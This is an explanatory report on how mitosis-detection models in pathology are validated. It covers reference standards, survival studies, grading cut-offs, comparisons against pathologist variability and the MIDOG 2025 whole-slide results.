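A panel of pathologists and a marker stain can label the same cell differently without either being wrong. For example, a cell in early prophase may be dividing while its nucleus still looks ordinary on the routine stain. That cell should be included in a count of the tumour's dividing cells, but not in a test of whether a model reads the routine stain as well as a pathologist, because no pathologist would have counted it.

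| Reference | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Panel vote on the routine stain | Would most readers call this cell a mitotic figure? |
| PHH3-assisted labels | Was this cell dividing? |
| PHH3 to find candidates, panel to judge them on the routine stain | Which dividing cells can most readers recognise? |

The last row describes the procedure that Ganz and colleagues propose. One expert uses the PHH3 image to find candidates, which takes less effort and misses fewer cells than searching the routine stain. Brown cells with a clear shape go straight into the reference. A panel judges the rest on the routine stain alone, with some look-alikes mixed in so that its members can't assume every cell they see was brown. The organisers of MIDOG 2025 had a similar aim, and according to *Mitosis Detection in the Wild*, they classed brown cells that resembled look-alikes on the routine stain as negatives.

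This procedure gives up some biological accuracy for a fairer test. In the 13-reader study, removing the 172 figures that the three pathologists could not recognise leaves 377 of the 549. A model that marked exactly those 377 cells would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.81 against the full PHH3-assisted labels. A developer who saw only the F1 might spend months trying to raise a score that perhaps no model can raise using the routine stain.

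The panel's vote also brings back some of the problem that PHH3 was supposed to solve, because the panel will usually reject a mitotic figure that few readers recognise, even though the brown stain shows that the cell was dividing. A test could keep such cells as a separate group, so that a model would not lose precision for correctly marking them or recall for missing cells that most readers also miss.

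### Survival as a test without cell labels

Researchers can also test a model's counts against how the tumours later behaved. This requires tumours from patients whose later history is known, but no labels on the test slides.

The largest such test is *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning*, from a group centred on Oslo University Hospital. The researchers trained five neural networks on breast cancer images from 73 patients in TUPAC16, using the original labels rather than the second panel's. They kept a detection if its average score across the five networks was at least 0.4. For each patient, they divided the number of detections by the area of the whole tumour, which a pathologist had outlined.

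They chose between versions of the model using 372 patients with uterine sarcoma, then ran the chosen version once on 14,571 slides from 7,128 other patients in 13 cohorts. They had already written down the main analysis and the outcome they would use for each cohort. This matters because a researcher who tries every possible outcome, cut-off and way of counting will find some that look good by chance.

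The main analysis was a Cox regression, which estimates how the rate of an event, such as a recurrence, changes with a measurement and expresses the change as a hazard ratio. The researchers used base-2 logarithms of the counts, so the hazard ratio gives the change in the rate for each doubling of the count. A value of 1.70 means the event happens at a 70 per cent higher rate when the count is twice as high, and a value of 1 means there is no link.

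| Cohort | Patients | Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Oslo 1 | 253 | Recurrence | 1.49 (1.01–2.19) |
| Prostate, Oslo 2 | 259 | Recurrence on blood test | 2.69 (1.74–4.15) |
| Prostate, Vestfold | 326 | Recurrence on blood test | 1.69 (1.12–2.56) |
| Prostate, northern Norway | 468 | Recurrence on blood test | 1.22 (0.98–1.51) |
| Bladder | 330 | Progression to a later stage | 1.64 (1.09–2.48) |
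| Breast, 1990–1998 | 307 | Distant recurrence | 1.70 (1.31–2.21) |
| Breast, 2000–2004 | 274 | Distant recurrence | 1.34 (1.05–1.70) |
| Endometrium | 1,132 | Recurrence | 1.42 (1.23–1.63) |
| Lung, Oslo | 922 | Death from the cancer | 1.36 (1.18–1.56) |
| Lung, northern Norway | 522 | Death from the cancer | 1.19 (1.00–1.42) |
| Colorectal, Cheltenham | 978 | Death from the cancer | 1.00 (0.85–1.18) |
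| Colorectal, QUASAR 2 trial | 1,124 | Death from the cancer | 0.86 (0.69–1.08) |
| Liver metastases of colorectal cancer | 233 | Death from any cause | 1.28 (1.02–1.59) |

The link between the model's counts and patient outcome was statistically significant in nine of the 13 cohorts and narrowly missed significance in two more. Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one significant result across 13 cohorts, so the counts clearly carry information about outcome, including in several cancers absent from the model's training data. Several of the researchers own shares in the company DoMore Diagnostics, but the fixed protocol limited how much they could shape the results.

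The hazard ratio of 1 in colorectal cancer is hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that mitotic counts may be a poor marker in this cancer because normal bowel lining also divides quickly. A model that counted badly in bowel tissue could produce the same result, and the study could not rule this out because it had no cell labels. The researchers' explanation is still more likely, since the best models in MIDOG 2022 did about as well on human colon cancer as on the other tumours.

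### Stage, treatment and miscounting

The main analysis compared the count with patient outcome without accounting for other influences on outcome, such as how far the cancer had spread and the treatment. When the researchers adjusted for established predictors, the count remained significantly associated with outcome only in lung cancer and in the liver metastases. In the other cohorts, the count may add little to those predictors, or there may have been too few patients to show a modest effect.

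Treatment can also hide a real link between the count and patient outcome. Breast cancer grade depends partly on the mitotic count and influences the choice of treatment. If patients with high counts receive chemotherapy more often, and it works, their outcomes will be closer to those of patients with low counts. A good count would then seem less useful than it is.

Comparing two counts in the same patients avoids some of these problems, because stage and treatment are the same for both. *Breast cancer survival prediction using an automated mitosis detection pipeline* (Stathonikos, Aubreville and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's counts with the microscope counts in the original reports for 912 breast cancers from one Dutch hospital. Both sets of mitotic scores separated the patients into groups with significantly different survival and added information after adjustment for age, tumour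 size and spread to the lymph nodes. The microscope scores separated the groups somewhat more sharply.

But the two methods often gave the same patient different scores, with a weighted kappa of only about 0.5 and a correlation of 0.58 between the counts. When they disagreed, at most one score was right, yet both methods predicted survival about equally well across the whole group. Survival can therefore show that two methods are similarly useful on average, but it is a poor way to find out which one counts correctly.

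Random miscounting weakens the link with survival without removing it. If a count has a reliability of 0.7, the logarithm of the measured hazard ratio is roughly 0.7 times its true value. A true hazard ratio of 1.70 per doubling of the count would be measured as about 1.45, which a cohort of reasonable size would still detect. Systematic miscounting can leave the hazard ratio unchanged. For example, a model that reports exactly twice the true count for every tumour only adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of each count.

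A model can predict outcome without counting cells. In *Validation of a deep learning-based AI model for breast cancer risk stratification*, Pouplier, Sharma and colleagues tested Stratipath Breast, a commercial program that sorts breast cancers into risk groups directly from the routine stain and reports no cell counts. None of the 2,466 Danish patients had received chemotherapy, so chemotherapy could not distort the comparison. The program's five risk groups predicted distant recurrence about as well as the standard grade, with a concordance index of 0.71 against 0.72. This index is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the earlier recurrence had the higher predicted risk, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Both analyses also included age, tumour size, lymph nodes and hormone receptors, which probably makes the two methods look more alike than they are.

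A program called a mitosis counter could do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose it often mistakes dark, misshapen nuclei for mitotic figures, and aggressive tumours have many such nuclei. Its false marks would help it predict survival. A doctor might be content with the prediction, but a pathologist who checked the marks would find many of them wrong, and the count would not mean what the grading rules assume.

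Tumour grade is an even less independent reference for a model's counts. In *MiTHras* (2026), the median model count rose with the grade of brain tumours, but pathologists use mitotic activity to assign some of those grades, so the comparison partly tests the model against readers again. *MiTHras* describes its associations between counts and outcome as exploratory.

### Cut-offs for a model that counts differently

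A model can rank tumours well and still give many patients the wrong score, because the cut-offs are based on pathologists' manual counts. In the older of the two Norwegian breast cancer cohorts, the pathologists counted a median of 3 mitotic figures in ten microscope fields. The model counted a median of 15 in the densest 2 square millimetres of each tumour (7.5 per square millimetre). Under the international cut-offs, at least half the tumours would get a mitotic score of 3 from the model's counts, and at least half would get a score of 1 from the pathologists' counts. Yet the two counts predicted recurrence about equally well.

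Part of the gap arises because the model searched the whole tumour for the densest area, and part because guidance tells pathologists to count only definite figures. Training labels based on PHH3 could widen the gap, and Aubreville and colleagues warn that a model trained on them might count more figures than the existing grading schemes allow for. Their 15 per cent increase would move a tumour from 7 figures to 8, which would raise its score from 1 to 2.

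Help from a model can shift pathologists' own counts in the same way. Some grading proposals for canine mast cell tumours put dogs with no mitotic figures in a group with a good outlook. In Bertram and colleagues' study, pathologists found no figures in 63 of 1,150 readings without help and in only 3 with full help, so almost no readings fell into that group.

If a program finds more mitotic figures in every tumour than human readers do, keeping the old cut-off has the same effect as lowering it. In earlier studies of these canine tumours, a count above 5 identified 32 to 55 per cent of the dogs that died of the tumour and wrongly flagged 1 to 9 per cent of the others. A cut-off of 2 identified 76 to 84 per cent but wrongly flagged 20 to 44 per cent. If a program doubled every count and the cut-off stayed at 5, the results would fall somewhere between these two, and more dogs would have treatment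 they did not need.

The simplest correction is to choose new cut-offs that keep the same share of tumours in each category. If pathologists give 62 per cent of breast cancers a mitotic score of 1, the developer sets the model's first cut-off so that 62 per cent of tumours fall below it. But with a kappa of 0.5 between the two methods, many patients would still change groups.

Researchers can instead choose cut-offs that best separate patients by outcome. A cut-off chosen this way will look better in the patients used to choose it than in others, so it needs to be tested in a second group. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Mitosis Scoring in Breast Cancer*, Ibrahim, Jahanifar and colleagues (2023) developed three scores in 1,715 patients, validated them in 859 and tested them in 757 from another source. The scores, all based on one model's detections, were mitotic figures per area of the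 whole tumour, per 1,000 tumour cells, and in a hotspot of 3 square millimetres. All three were linked to survival, but the counts and the best cut-offs differed significantly, and only the hotspot score predicted survival independently of other factors.

New cut-offs are not always necessary. Stathonikos and colleagues kept the existing international cut-offs, and their model's scores still separated patients by survival. The model had learned from routine-stain labels, and they set its confidence threshold to match those labels, so its counts may already have been closer to a pathologist's.

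No single correction factor will work for every tumour, because a model's overcount depends on how many look-alikes the tissue contains. Cut-offs set on one mixture of tumours may therefore be wrong for another. The Oslo group recommends setting them separately for each type of cancer, and Bertram and colleagues think each program may need its own. A laboratory that changes its scanner or installs a new version of the model would then have to recheck its cut-offs.

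## Which human error rate a model should match

Before a laboratory uses a model to count cells, developers usually require it to be as good as a pathologist. But pathologists differ greatly, and the same pathologist counts better with more time and help, so whether a model passes can depend on which pathologist it is compared with and under what conditions.

### What "human-level" can mean

A developer who says a model matches pathologists may mean that it agrees with a panel as often as the average pathologist does, or as often as the best one does. In the 1000 Mitoses Project, individual pathologists had a median agreement rate of 80.2 per cent, and the highest rate was 95.7 per cent. A model at 85 per cent would have done better than more than half of them but been 10.7 percentage points below the best.

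"Human-level" can also mean that the model agrees with readers as well as they agree with one another. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because both readers' mistakes reduce their agreement. Suppose each reader finds 80 per cent of the mitotic figures, 80 per cent of each reader's marks are right, and their mistakes are independent. Each reader then has an F1 of 0.80 against the truth, but the two have an F1 of about 0.64 with each other. A model with an F1 of 0.70 against a very accurate panel would exceed 0.64 even though it is worse than either reader. Researchers should therefore compare the model's score against a panel with a reader's score against the same panel, and compare the agreement between two readers only with the agreement between the model and one reader.

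Human error rates also depend on working conditions. When 23 pathologists counted mitotic figures in canine tumours, they put 76 per cent of the tumours on the correct side of the cut-off unaided and 92 per cent with a model's full help. A laboratory that wants to replace routine counting should compare the model with readers who work as they normally do, on whole slides and with little time. To find out whether the model recognises cells as well as a person can, researchers need to compare it with readers who have plenty of time and perhaps a PHH3 stain.

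### The argument from human disagreement

Most claims that a model can replace a pathologist rest on the argument that the model differs from a pathologist by no more than two qualified pathologists differ from each other on the same tumour. By this argument, the patient loses nothing if the model does the counting, because the count already depends on which pathologist gets the slide.

The argument has some merit, because nobody has a perfect reference for mitotic figures, and a laboratory that waited for one would keep using readers who may be no better than the model. But following the argument can also lead a laboratory to accept some poor models.

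When readers disagree widely, hardly any model can fail a comparison with them. In the canine tumours, the pathologists' totals for identical areas ranged from 1,263 to 4,412, so a model could report any total in that range and still fall "within human variability". Such a model would be a fair substitute for a pathologist picked at random, but the range is wide because practice is poor, and it can be narrowed. In the Ki67 Working Group's studies, the ICC between laboratories was 0.71 when each used its own method and 0.94 after they had practised a common one. A model that matched the untrained laboratories might look poor next to the trained ones, so a laboratory should first find out how closely its readers could agree with a little effort.

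A model can have a lower average error than a reader and still make rare large errors. Suppose a reader is off by 2 mitotic figures on each of 100 tumours, while a model is exactly right on 95 and counts 30 too many on the other five, where the tissue is damaged. The model's average error is 1.5 figures and the reader's is 2, but the model has probably given five patients the wrong mitotic score. Similarly, in the Dutch study by Veta and colleagues, the model and a reader were two score levels apart more than six times as often as two readers were. A pathologist who looks at the model's marks would notice most errors of that size, which is a good reason to keep a pathologist involved rather than replace one with the model.

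A biased model affects every patient in every hospital that uses it, whereas a pathologist who counts too many cells affects only their own patients. A steady bias is easier to correct than scattered errors, for example with new cut-offs, but somebody has to measure it first. Comparing the model with a panel won't reveal a bias that the panel shares. In MIDOG 2022, the experts' vote missed 29 per cent of the mitotic figures in the PHH3-assisted labels, and the models learned to miss mostly the same ones.

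Finally, the readers in a test may not be typical of pathologists in practice. They are often specialists, and in the Japanese ASTRAL study, local pathologists' estimates differed from a specialist committee's by more than 20 points in a fifth of the samples. Specialists who have agreed on criteria beforehand will probably differ less from one another than ordinary readers do, which makes the test harder for the model, while hurried or inexperienced readers make it easier.

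Researchers who test a model in several hospitals also have to separate its errors from differences in how local pathologists grade. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for testing a model that grades prostate biopsies, a task on which kappa between pathologists ranges from 0.30 to 0.70. Each hospital's own pathologists graded its slides, so lower agreement in one hospital could mean that the model had failed there or that the local pathologists graded differently. The researchers therefore had one experienced pathologist regrade a sample from every hospital. This gives the model a consistent standard, but one based on a single pathologist's judgment.

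In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) say that researchers should use words such as "accuracy" and "sensitivity" only when they compare a model with a widely agreed gold standard or, if there is none, a substitute that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. Otherwise, they should report agreement. By this rule, most claims of "human-level accuracy" in counting cells on the routine stain are claims about agreement with a few readers.

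### Leaving each reader out in turn

Suppose three readers count 8, 11 and 14 mitotic figures in a tumour. Reader 1 is 3 figures below the panel mean of 11, but reader 1's own count lowers that mean. Reader 1 is 4.5 figures below the other two readers' mean of 12.5.

For a panel of k readers, the general rule is

gap from the panel mean = gap from the mean of the others × (k − 1) / k

Including a reader's own count in the panel mean shrinks that reader's apparent error by a third in a panel of three and by a twelfth in a panel of twelve. A model's count is not part of the mean, so its apparent error does not shrink this way.

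The fair method is to leave out each reader in turn and compare both that reader and the model with the readers who remain. Suppose a model counts 13 figures in the same tumour:

| Reader left out | Reader's count | Mean of the other two | Reader's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 8 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Reader 2 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Reader 3 | 14 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Average | | | 3.0 | 2.0 |

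Against the full panel mean of 11, the readers' errors are 3, 0 and 3, an average of 2. The model's error is also 2, so this unfair comparison gives a tie, although the model is ahead in the fair one.

One tumour proves nothing, but the effect persists over many. Suppose the readers' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 figures, and the model is exactly as good as a reader. The typical gaps (as standard deviations) are then:

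| Comparison | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| Reader and the mean of all three readers | 2.4 |
| Model and the mean of all three readers | 3.5 |
| Reader and the mean of the other two | 3.7 |
| Model and the mean of the same two | 3.7 |

When both are compared with the full panel, a model that is as good as a reader looks about 40 per cent worse. Comparing the model with all three readers, but each reader with only the other two, favours the model by about 6 per cent because an average of three counts varies less than an average of two.

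The effect can be larger for yes-or-no labels, because one reader sometimes casts the deciding vote. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* tested a model that detects prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. Seven reviewers labelled the recordings, and a majority found such seizures in eight. Against this majority, reviewer 1 had a sensitivity of 75 per cent and the model 87.5 per cent. Without reviewer 1's vote, only five recordings remained positive. Reviewer 1's sensitivity fell to 60 per cent and the model's rose to 100. Another reviewer's fell from 87.5 to 75 per cent. The model's lead over reviewer 1 grew from 12.5 points to 40 although no one's answers changed, but percentages based on so few positive recordings are very uncertain.

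### Interchangeability and non-inferiority

Researchers can also avoid a panel average by using pairwise comparison, in which they measure the gap between the model and each reader and between each pair of readers. In the example above, the model's count of 13 differs from the readers' counts by 5, 2 and 1, an average of 2.7, while the readers' counts differ from one another by 3, 3 and 6, an average of 4.

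An interchangeability test turns this into a statistic. It estimates whether results would vary more if the model replaced one of the readers. For numbers such as counts, Obuchowski's individual equivalence index is

γ = average of (model − reader)² − average of (reader − another reader)²

For the tumour above, the first average is (25 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 10 and the second is (9 + 9 + 36) / 3 = 18, so γ is −8. A researcher would average over many tumours. A value of zero or less means the model is at least as close to a reader as another reader would be. Because the index squares the gaps, a few large errors raise it much more than they raise an average error, which partly addresses the worry about averages.

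In *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, Hu, Sahiner and colleagues adapted the index to outlines that readers and models draw on medical images. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the paper is a research proposal, not official guidance. They replaced the squared gap with 1 minus the Dice coefficient. For each image, they take the model's average difference from the readers and subtract the readers' average difference from one another. They then average the results over images.

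The Dice coefficient is the same quantity as F1, so the method also works for marks on cells. In the Dutch study, F1 averaged 0.61 between two readers and 0.53 between the model and a reader, so replacing a reader with the model would have lowered cell-level agreement by about 0.08. The method applies only roughly here, because those F1 scores pool the marks from all the tumours.

Interchangeability does not require a reference standard, which is its main attraction and also its main weakness. Suppose each reader's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the model has a steady bias of b and a random error with a standard deviation of m, all independent. Then

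γ = m² + b² − σ²

The more readers' counts vary, the larger the bias a model can have and still get a γ of zero. If σ is 3 mitotic figures, a model with no random error could count 3 too many in every tumour and still have a γ of zero. On the Dutch cut-offs, it would give every tumour with 4 to 6 or 10 to 12 figures a mitotic score one point too high.

The index can also give a perfect model a worse score than a flawed one. If all the readers miss the same 4 faint figures in a typical tumour, a perfect model differs from each reader by those 4 as well as by that reader's individual errors. With σ at 3, its γ is 16 − 9 = 7, while a model that misses the same 4 figures and makes no other errors gets −9. Interchangeability therefore shows whether a model agrees with the readers as well as they agree with each other, but it is little evidence that their counts are right.

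Hu and colleagues test whether the model–reader gap differs from the reader–reader gap. Citing FDA guidance, they warn that if the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, that doesn't show the two gaps are the same. Smaller studies have wider intervals, so a poor model passes more easily if including zero is the criterion.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the model is not much worse than a reader. The researchers set the largest shortfall they would accept, called the margin, in advance, and the model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the shortfall lies below it. Suppose the model's average error is 0.3 figures larger than a reader's and the margin is 1 figure. With 25 tumours, the interval might run from −2.1 to 2.7. The difference would not be statistically significant, but the model would fail because its error could be 2.7 figures larger than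 the reader's. With 400 tumours, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.9, and the model would pass.

The result depends heavily on the margin. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* gives an example of a margin for an interchangeability test, though it compares two X-ray views of children's hips instead of a model with readers. Four readers measured the same angle on both views, in two sessions at least four weeks apart. The views would count as interchangeable if the upper confidence limit for the square root of γ was below 3 degrees, a margin the researchers had chosen by consensus before the analysis. Taking the square root puts the result in degrees, so a doctor can judge whether the margin is sensible. For mitotic counts, a margin on the share of tumours that get the wrong score would be more useful than a margin on the number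 of mitotic figures, because one extra figure matters only near a cut-off.

Researchers can also directly test replacing a human reader with a model. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* compares two ways of reading photographs of the back of the eye. Either two people read each image or a person and a model do, and another person reads it if the first two answers differ. If they differ for 20 per cent of images in both schemes, the scheme with two people needs 2.2 human readings per image and the scheme with a model needs 1.2. The researchers compare the final decisions on the same images with a McNemar test, which uses only the images on which one scheme was right and the other wrong. This measures how replacing a reader affects the final diagnosis, but a McNemar test without a margin can't prove that the two schemes are equally good.

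### Several readers, with and without the model

Many models help pathologists instead of replacing them. For these, the relevant error rate is that of the pathologist using the model. A multi-reader multi-case study measures this rate by having several readers judge the same cases with and without the model. The analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger groups, so the result applies to new readers and new patients.

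*Quantitative Glandular Tissue Component Assessment on Breast Ultrasound* uses a typical schedule. Four radiologists with one to eight years of experience in breast ultrasound classified images without the model. Four weeks later, they classified the same images in a new random order with the model's suggestions, which they could accept or change. This gap, called a washout period, gives readers time to forget the images. But all four worked without the model first, so practice could explain part of any improvement. It would be better to have half the readers start with the model.

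Four readers are also too few to show how much the model would help readers in general. If a model raised four readers' F1 by 2, 4, 12 and 14 points, the average gain would be 8 points, but the 95 per cent interval that allows for variation between readers would run from about −1 to 17, however many slides they read. An analysis that allows only for variation between slides could give a much narrower interval, but it would apply only to those four people. The ultrasound researchers chose their radiologists by availability, so even a clear result would be hard to extend to other radiologists.

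With a good reference standard, this kind of study can show that a model improves readers' work, but not that the model would do as well alone. In the canine tumours, the model alone had an F1 of 0.83, slightly better than the pathologists who used its marks, but it could easily do worse than them on slides unlike its training data.

### The experts in MIDOG 2021

The winning model in the MIDOG 2021 competition had an F1 of 0.748 (95 per cent interval 0.704–0.781) on 80 breast cancers, and Aubreville and colleagues report that it outperformed six experts on the same task. In their paper on the 2022 competition, they put the F1 of human experts on breast cancer at 0.563, so the gap is large.

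Part of the models' lead could come from learning the panel's habits. The three pathologists who labelled the test regions had also labelled the training data, which gave the models 150 regions from which to learn how these three label cells. Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues (2023), in *The MIDOG Challenge 2021*, therefore scored everyone again against a new consensus of five experts. The best model's F1 was almost unchanged at 0.742, and it still beat every expert. Since there were six experts and the consensus used five, each expert may have been left out in turn. If the consensus always used the same five, those experts were scored against a consensus they had helped to form, and the model still beat them. In either case, the comparison did not have the bias against experts that the leave-one-out calculation guards against.

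The panel worked under better conditions than an expert who searches a region unaided. A detector proposed cells that the first pathologist had overlooked, and the other two pathologists only had to classify candidates. An expert without such proposals will miss some figures that the panel included, and each miss counts as an error. How much of the gap this explains depends on the experts' tools and time. The result is therefore evidence that the best models search more consistently than one expert, and weaker evidence that they judge a given cell better.

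A model can also score higher than every expert without detecting anything they miss. Because it trains on majority labels, it learns the typical reader's judgement without any one reader's quirks or lapses, and scoring against a majority rewards this. Matching the typical reader has some value, but perhaps not much, since on the restained slides from the 2022 competition, the experts' majority vote matched the PHH3-assisted labels only a little better than two of the individual experts did.

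The experts and the models both saw only regions of 2 square millimetres that a pathologist had chosen. Experts normally work with the whole slide, so they lost some of the context they rely on. The regions also left out the dead tissue and blurred areas elsewhere on the slide, which Aubreville and colleagues name as a source of difficult look-alikes for the models. Aubreville and colleagues pooled the marks from all the slides into one F1, which depends mostly on tumours with many mitotic figures. A laboratory would want to know whether the model also beats experts on a tumour with six or seven.

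The models probably had room to improve as well. Combining the five best methods by majority vote raised the F1 to 0.773, so a model could beat six experts without reaching the highest score the labels allowed. The researchers also found that several cells that most models marked, and that counted as errors, were probably figures the panel had missed.

### A model as the fourth reader for Ki-67

*Automated Assessment of Ki-67 Labeling Index Using Cell-Level Detection and Classification* (2026), by Tsuneki, Li and Kanavati of Medmain, a company that develops AI for pathology, compared a model with three pathologists who each had more than ten years of experience. The model finds the nuclei in an image, classifies each as stained or unstained, and calculates the percentage that are stained. The pathologists followed their usual practice to give their own Ki-67 index for 20 small image patches,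 each from a different slide.

The ICC was 0.93 (0.82–0.97) among the three pathologists and 0.95 (0.89–0.98) with the model as a fourth reader. Tsuneki and colleagues conclude that the model's variation lies within the range of human variation.

The rise in the ICC is weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper does not state whether the ICC describes one reader or the average of all the readers. If it describes the average, then by the Spearman–Brown formula, adding any fourth reader who agrees with the others as well as they agree with one another would raise it from 0.93 to 0.95. If it describes one reader, the model agreed with the pathologists better than they agreed with one another, which is more impressive.

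Neither version would reveal a moderate bias. Suppose the patches' true values have a standard deviation of 25 points and each reader's random error has a standard deviation of 7, which gives an ICC of 0.93. Adding a fourth reader with the same random error who also reads every patch 8 points too high would lower the ICC only to 0.91. With 20 patches, a drop that small would be indistinguishable from chance.

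The errors in percentage points are more informative:

| Model compared with | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 3.9 points |
| Pathologist 2 | 5.1 points |
| Pathologist 3 | 4.4 points |
| Median of the three | 3.3 points |

These errors are small. The average difference from the median, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out, was 2.5 points. If the average absolute error was 3.3 points, almost nine tenths of the total error was in one direction. Tsuneki and colleagues call this bias minimal, which is fair for a tumour at 60 per cent but less fair for one at 8 or 18 per cent, close to the cut-offs they used.

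To judge whether 3.3 points is a human error rate, we need to measure the pathologists' errors in the same way. The median of three values is always one pathologist's answer, so pathologists scored against it would, on average, have zero error on at least a third of the patches. A fair comparison would leave out each pathologist in turn and score both that pathologist and the model against the other two.

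The patches were also mostly easy to classify. By the pathologists' median, 16 of the 20 were above 20 per cent, two were between 10 and 20, and two were below 10. The model's category differed from the pathologists' for one patch, giving a kappa of 0.87. Four patches at or below 20 per cent are too few to show how the model would perform in the middle range, where pathologists in the Working Group's studies disagreed most.

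The study could have used a better reference. Pathologists had labelled about 480,000 individual nuclei as stained or unstained to train and test the part of the model that classifies nuclei, but the 20 patches in the comparison had only the three pathologists' overall estimates. With every nucleus in those patches labelled too, the study could have measured how far the model and each pathologist were from a full count, and so tested whether the model was more accurate than the pathologists. Agreement among the model and the three pathologists can't show that.

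## How accurate model counts are in different tissue

Most of the tests described so far covered only areas that pathologists had picked, but a laboratory may want to run a model over the whole slide. The 2025 MIDOG competition was the first to test mitosis models outside hotspots as well, and *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* gives its results.

### Three kinds of region

The organisers used one slide from each of 122 human, canine and feline patients with twelve types of tumour. Ten types came from the 2022 competition. The two new ones were human glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and human lung adenocarcinoma. The organisers took up to three separate regions of 2 square millimetres from each slide:

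- a hotspot, which a veterinary pathologist chose in the usual way, in dense and well-preserved tumour
- a random region, which a program drew from anywhere on the slide with at least 80 per cent tissue
- a difficult region, which a veterinary pathologist chose because it was full of look-alikes such as dying cells, dark nuclei, inflammatory cells and ink, or because it was blurred or folded

One slide had too little tissue for a random region, which left 365 regions in all.

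Random regions can fall outside the tumour. A program that first outlines the cancer, like the one Simmat and colleagues tested, would skip some of that tissue, so the random regions are a slightly harsh test for it.

### What the kappa of 0.48 covers

One pathologist searched each newly labelled region with the PHH3 image available and marked both mitotic figures and look-alikes. A second pathologist classified every marked cell from a crop about 30 micrometres wide, using only the routine stain and without knowing the first pathologist's label. A third pathologist settled the disagreements. Agreement between the first two had a kappa of 0.48. If each of them called between 30 and 50 per cent of the cells mitotic figures, the third pathologist decided about 22 to 26 per cent of the labels.

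This kappa doesn't show how well two pathologists agree when they count. Some of the disagreement arises because the first could see the marker stain and the whole region, and the second could see neither. The kappa also covers only cells the first pathologist had marked, all of which were mitotic figures or resembled them. This makes kappa look worse than cell-level agreement. The same answers would give an F1 of about 0.64 to 0.74, close to the agreement between the two panels that labelled the TUPAC16 images. But the kappa leaves out any figure that only the second pathologist would have found in their own search. It also doesn't describe the final labels, which include the third pathologist's decisions.

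For 100 of the 122 hotspots, the organisers kept the labels from 2022, when three pathologists voted on the routine stain. They expect this difference in method to matter little, because a majority of three decided the labels both times.

### From F1 to a count error

The 14 models in the final ranking had F1 scores from 0.538 to 0.740 over all regions. The organisers' baseline, an ordinary object detector, scored 0.688, level with tenth place.

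Precision and recall also show whether a model counts too many cells or too few. The number of cells that the model and the reference share equals the model's total times its precision, and also the reference total times the model's recall. Therefore

model's total / reference total = recall / precision

The table applies this to the average precision and recall of the competing models. The last three columns are per 100 mitotic figures in the reference.

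| Region | F1 | Precision | Recall | Figures found | False marks | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.735 | 0.805 | 0.682 | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Random | 0.638 | 0.614 | 0.685 | 69 | 43 | 112 |
| Difficult | 0.479 | 0.400 | 0.662 | 66 | 99 | 165 |

A typical model counted about 15 per cent too few figures in hotspots, 12 per cent too many in random regions and 65 per cent too many in difficult ones. These are rough estimates for a hypothetical average model, since individual entries could err in either direction. Models found about two thirds of the figures in all three types of region, and nearly all the difference in their counts came from false positives.

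The organisers report that the false positive rate was 208 per cent higher in difficult regions than in hotspots. This rate is the share of a model's marks that were false, which rose from 19.5 to 60 per cent. Difficult regions held the fewest real figures, so the share would be higher there even if a model made no more false marks per square millimetre.

The effect of the overcount depends on how many figures there are. In a region with two real figures, a 65 per cent overcount adds about one cell, which changes no breast cancer score. The larger risk is that a program will pick the wrong region as the hotspot. At these average rates, it would mark 17 figures in a hotspot with 20 real ones and 18 in a difficult region with only 11, so it would select the region with the dying cells for the pathologist to check.

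F1 doesn't show whether a model counts too many or too few mitotic figures, because swapping precision and recall leaves it unchanged. If the model's average hotspot precision and recall were swapped, its F1 would be the same, but it would count 18 per cent too many figures instead of 15 per cent too few. For a breast cancer with 13 figures, it would count 15 instead of 11, which would raise the score from 2 to 3 on the international cut-offs.

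The possible range is surprisingly wide. For a model with an F1 of F,

lowest total = F / (2 − F) × reference total

highest total = (2 − F) / F × reference total

A model with the winning F1 of 0.740 could give a total anywhere from 41 per cent too low to 70 per cent too high. The total would be lowest if the model made no false marks and highest if it missed nothing.

Teams can also shift a model's total by changing its confidence threshold. The organisers therefore also averaged each model's recall over many thresholds, allowing up to eight false marks per region. The winner by F1 came twelfth of 14 on this second measure. A good choice of threshold probably explains part of its win, though a model that outputs only its more confident marks also does badly on the second measure.

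### How much could be label noise

In hotspots, the average model's F1 of 0.735 may be close to the highest score that label errors allow. Most of these hotspots kept their 2022 labels, and a model that reproduced the PHH3-assisted labels would score about 0.76 against them. The two TUPAC16 panels give a higher estimate of this limit, about 0.84. Even with that limit, label errors could account for more than half of the gap between the average model and a perfect score.

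The models' undercount in hotspots is larger when measured against the PHH3-assisted labels, which contained 15 per cent more mitotic figures than the vote. A model that counts 15 per cent fewer figures than the vote counts about 26 per cent fewer than the PHH3-assisted labels contain.

Label noise can't explain why models are less accurate in difficult regions than in hotspots. A model's recall falls when a panel wrongly accepts look-alike cells, but average recall hardly changed, from 0.682 in hotspots to 0.662 in difficult regions.

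Mitotic figures that a panel misses lower a model's measured precision, which was half as high in difficult regions as in hotspots. Missed figures could explain the whole drop only if the panel had listed half as large a share of the real figures in the difficult regions as in the hotspots. That is unlikely, because the pathologist who searched the difficult regions had the PHH3 image, while the vote on most hotspots used the routine stain alone. Some marks counted as false may still be dividing cells, because the organisers classed cells that stained brown for PHH3 but resembled look-alikes as negatives.

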